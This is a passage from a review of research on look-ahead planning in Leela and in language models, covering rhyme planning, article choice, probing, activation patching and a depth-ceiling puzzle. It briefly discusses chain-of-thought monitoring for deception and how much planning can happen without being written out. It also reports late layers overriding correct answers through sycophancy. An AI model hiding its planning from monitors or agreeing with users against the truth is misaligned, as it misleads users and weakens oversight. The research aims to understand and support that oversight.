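Leela's output head ties each move to two squares, which also gave researchers a hint about where to look for later moves. A language model computes its scores for every possible next token from the vector at the latest position, which gives no such hint about where it might keep information about a word ten tokens ahead. The logit lens is also more limited in a language model because, as Sandmann and colleagues point out, it can decode from only one position at a time, whereas in Leela it uses all 64 squares together.

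Differences in training probably matter more to this inference than any of these details. Leela's policy learned to match the results of a search, so training directly rewarded it for finding the first move of a deep combination. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of existing text. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, relay Bachmann and Nagarajan's suggestion that this may encourage planning less, because the model always sees the real preceding text during training. If it fails to choose "an" in preparation for "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when models learn from their own outputs, as they do in some reinforcement learning. The Sokoban networks fit this expectation, since they learned to plan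 from rewards, without search results to imitate. Look-ahead in Leela is therefore weak evidence of how often next-token prediction alone would produce it.

Most text also has many acceptable continuations, whereas the puzzles used to study Leela have one best line. Researchers who study language models avoid this problem by choosing tasks where a later word restricts the earlier ones, such as rhyming verse. Like the puzzle filter, this limits their results to an unusual set of cases. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used ordinary text as a control. In three large models, probes predicted the token eight places ahead about as well as guessing from word frequencies would. The models may not have planned those tokens, or several continuations may still have been open.

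Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can also plan in text. Sandmann and colleagues compare the way such models learn with Leela's training. For each problem, the model samples several complete chains of thought, and training raises the probability of the tokens in chains that reach the right answer. In both cases, the network learns to produce what a search has found. However, MCTS can find a good move even when the network gave it a low probability, while sampling finds a good chain only as often as the model writes one. Sandmann and colleagues infer that training a reasoning model would rarely correct a bias like Leela's caution. The argument is plausible, but they haven't tested it.

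A single forward pass of a reasoning model corresponds roughly to Leela without its search program. Planning within that pass may account for only a small part of what the whole system can do, but nobody can check that planning by reading the chain of thought.

### When a readable future counts as a plan

The first studies of this question tested whether later words can be read from a model's activations. In *Future Lens* (2023), Pal, Sun and colleagues showed that later tokens can to some extent be decoded from a single vector at an earlier position. Jenner and colleagues point out that this work did not focus on whether such information influences the model's next token. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), by Wu and colleagues, studied representations that do not help predict the next token. Dong and colleagues (2025) asked models to write stories, probed the activations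 on the prompt for information about the upcoming text, and treated successful probing as evidence of planning.

Hanna and Ameisen consider this standard too weak, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, even though counting requires no plan. They propose two conditions. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must cause it to write the word, which they call forward planning. The same representation must also cause the model to write text that prepares for the word, which they call backward planning.

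Their example is the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning, but it would be backward planning only if the representation also caused the model to write "is", which is unlikely because "is" fits any capital. Backward planning is closer to look-ahead in chess, where the third move has to influence the choice of the first.

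### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known evidence of planning in a language model comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced its computations with sparse features, as Lin and colleagues later did with BT4. Lindsey's team gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

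Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* reports that a feature for words that rhyme with "it" was active at the start of the second line. The line ended in "jaguar" when the researchers suppressed this feature, and in "habit" when they suppressed only "rabbit". They had guessed that the model wrote word by word without much forethought, according to Anthropic.

According to Hanna and Ameisen, the interventions changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the result meets both of their conditions. It resembles the Sokoban experiment in which researchers edited a later step of the plan and the agent changed its first move to match. Nobody has done this with Leela, so on this point the evidence from a language model is better than that from chess. But Claude's weights are not public, so outside researchers have had to look for the same behaviour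 in other models.

### Mixed results in open models

Hanna and Ameisen first tested a much shorter plan. They gave five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural ending is "an accountant", so a model has to anticipate the noun to choose the right article. All five models chose "a" correctly more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did so for "an". The two smallest always chose "a", the more common article.

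The researchers then looked for features that represent the planned noun and were active before the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to choose "an" where they had previously chosen it correctly. Multiplying the features by five greatly improved the models' choices where they had previously chosen wrongly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Boosting random features did not help. Neither intervention had much effect where the right article was "a", which a model can choose by default.

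The "accountant" feature might promote "an" only because the two words have similar directions in activation space. To test this, the researchers boosted the planning features but froze all the others, so the boost could only affect the output directly. The effect was much weaker, so most of the influence must pass through other features, including some that represent the choice between "a" and "an".

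A model may also treat "an accountant" as a single unit, in which case it has nothing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen reply that they found similar planning with sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model must choose "is" because the next word will be "1". A stored phrase is a less likely explanation here. A third task, using Spanish articles, was less successful.

The same models showed little planning when they had to complete rhyming couplets. Given 985 first lines, the largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or 80% if matching vowels were enough. It seems to begin the second line without much of a plan. Near the end of that line, it attends back to the end of the first line and retrieves the sound it has to match.

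To test for planning, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and boosted those for a different one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word and steered the models towards the new rhyme again, they produced it about as often from the original line as from the altered one.

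A few features, however, represented a specific word, such as "night", before the model wrote it. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted such features while the larger models continued short stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase to fit the word in, such as "in the night". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the effect depended heavily on the strength of the boost.

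Ma and Rui compared 14 models from three families. They wanted to know whether a model has gathered the information it needs for the rhyme by the line break, before it writes the second line. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at each position, and in the largest model of each family the probe at the line break did clearly better than the probe at the next word. They then tested whether the models use what is stored there. They took two prompts whose first lines end in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", and patched activations from one into the other. The table shows how often the second line then rhymed with the other prompt's word when they patched all layers at one position:

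| Model | Patched at the rhyme word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break. Patching one layer at a time showed that the rhyme word has a strong effect in its early layers and that the line break takes over at around layer 30. The other models keep referring back to the rhyme word while they write, even though probes can read information about the rhyme at the line break in the two largest. A researcher using only probes would have wrongly concluded that those two models rely on a plan stored there. According to Ma and Rui, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters also depend on the rhyme word.

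The result for Gemma-3-27B does not demonstrate planning in the stricter sense. The patch changes the sound that the second line has to match, and the test measures only whether the line ends in that sound. The model may have stored "rhyme with fear" at the line break without yet selecting the word "appear". Ma and Rui did not test whether the model chose the words in between to lead up to the rhyme. They also used only five pairs of prompts, and the effect at the best single layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. It is unclear why only Gemma-3-27B shows this effect. Size alone can't explain it, because Llama-3.1-70B is much larger.

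### How many steps fit into one pass

Rhymes show whether a model prepares for a later word, but not how many dependent steps it can work through before it answers. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured the number of steps with a puzzle of labelled points, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives the links between points and a target, which is the end of one branch. It must name the first point on the way from the centre to the target.

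Suppose one branch runs from the centre through A and B to C, another runs through X and Y to Z, and the target is C. The links at the centre look alike, so the model has to trace the route from C to B to A, or try the branches from the centre outwards. Xu and colleagues define the depth as the number of points in a branch, which is 3 here. They count a model as able to plan at a given depth if it does detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches, so the results below are generous:

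| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6M parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning off | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

When Xu and colleagues instead trained models to write out the backward route, the models solved puzzles of depth 20, the greatest depth tested, after 20 training updates. The task itself is therefore easy, and the hard part is learning to do it without writing anything down. Xu and colleagues conclude that models may have to write out complex plans, which would help people who monitor chains of thought for signs of deception.

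This conclusion depends partly on how the researchers trained the models. Each model saw puzzles of only one depth and received no credit for partial solutions. Models trained on depth 5 solved some puzzles of depth 8, although no model could learn depth 8 directly. Xu and colleagues also cite work by Saparov and colleagues, whose small transformers managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard cases. Ordinary training data also contains problems of many depths, as do Leela's games, where a network can learn mates in one before it learns mates in three. A model that has practised a task at every level of difficulty could therefore have a higher limit than the models in this experiment. GPT-5.4 was not trained this way for the experiment, so its result is better evidence of what a large model can do, though only for one artificial puzzle and for the version released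 in March 2026.

Cruz also found that Leela's look-ahead fades at about the seventh move. The similarity to GPT-5.4's result is probably a coincidence, because a step in the puzzle follows one link, while a chess move changes the position and lets the opponent choose a reply.

The small transformer seems to solve the puzzle by working backwards. When it succeeds with three or more branches, its attention concentrates on the links between the target and the centre, and when it fails, its attention is spread almost evenly over all the branches. Jenner suggested that Leela might likewise start from an attractive checkmate and look for a move that prepares it. Both explanations are still hypotheses, and the small transformer's attention patterns are only correlated with its success.

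### Right answers that later layers override

Sandmann and colleagues cite two parallels in language models to Leela's forgotten puzzles. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2024), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt studied prompts that contain examples with wrong answers. The correct answer to a new question was often readable in the middle layers, but the late layers replaced it with one that followed the wrong examples. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues report a similar override caused by sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user.

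These cases show that a wrong output does not prove that a network lacks the right answer. They are less similar to Leela's forgotten puzzles than the word "override" suggests. In both language model cases, something in the prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas a chess position contains no similar push towards safe play. Following the examples in a prompt may be what the user wants, if the examples are meant to define an unusual task. The correct answer in the middle layers could also be a recalled fact, in which case no multi-step calculation was overridden.

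Sandmann and colleagues give a general reason to expect overrides. Almost every model learns by reducing its average error over a large set of examples, so it acquires preferences that are right on average but will sometimes conflict with a correct calculation. If the late layers resolve such conflicts, they will sometimes do so wrongly. But the experiments on Leela can't show how general this is, and there is no Leela network without the unusual rescaling to use for comparison.

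Hanna and Ameisen describe a failure that looks similar but seems to have a different cause. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". In the related task with "a" and "an", the mid-sized models had far fewer active planning features when they failed than when they succeeded. The information about the later word seems to have been too weak to affect the choice, rather than strong at first and later overridden. To tell the two failures apart in a language model, researchers would have to follow the right answer from layer to layer, as Sandmann and colleagues did in Leela.

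### Methods, possibility and mechanism

The methods have transferred best. Ma and Rui combined probes with activation patching, as Jenner and colleagues had done on Leela, and cite the chess study as part of their motivation. Both tools predate the chess work, so its own contribution to the methods is mainly using a weaker network to choose the inputs. Jenner believes this technique would be useful beyond chess. Neither Ma and Rui nor Hanna and Ameisen used it, but it would suit their tasks. For example, researchers could collect sentences where the largest Qwen model correctly chooses "an" and the smallest does not, then make small changes to each sentence that affect only the large model's choice.

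The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku and the tests with "a" and "an" provide direct evidence that a later word can influence an earlier one, so the case that language models can learn to look ahead no longer depends on chess. The results also suggest that the ability depends on the model and the task. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improves with size but that even their largest model rarely plans several tokens ahead. They studied no model larger than 14 billion parameters with these methods, so their negative results may not apply to the strongest models. Chess remains useful as an example of look-ahead over longer sequences, where researchers can check each later move against a known line.

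There is little reason to expect Leela's specific mechanism to transfer to language models. Its piece movement heads depend on the geometry of the board, and L12H12 depends on attention in both directions. The nearest counterpart is a set of five heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry information about the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break. When Ma and Rui patched only the path through these heads, they reproduced 90% of the effect of patching everything at the line break. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, whereas one head in Leela stood out clearly. Gemma's heads also carry information from a word already in the text, while L12H12 carries it from the square of a future move. Hanna and Ameisen found that even within one family of language models, choosing an article and completing a couplet use different mechanisms, which makes transfer from a chess network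 unlikely.

Chess models that read only written game records, such as Karvonen's, could help show which differences matter. They play the same game as Leela but process it from left to right and learn from human games instead of search results. Jenner told Filan that he would like to know whether such models use their internal board to plan. He expected the experiments to be harder, because researchers would have to read the board with an imperfect probe. The existing models are also much weaker than Leela, so they may not plan at all.
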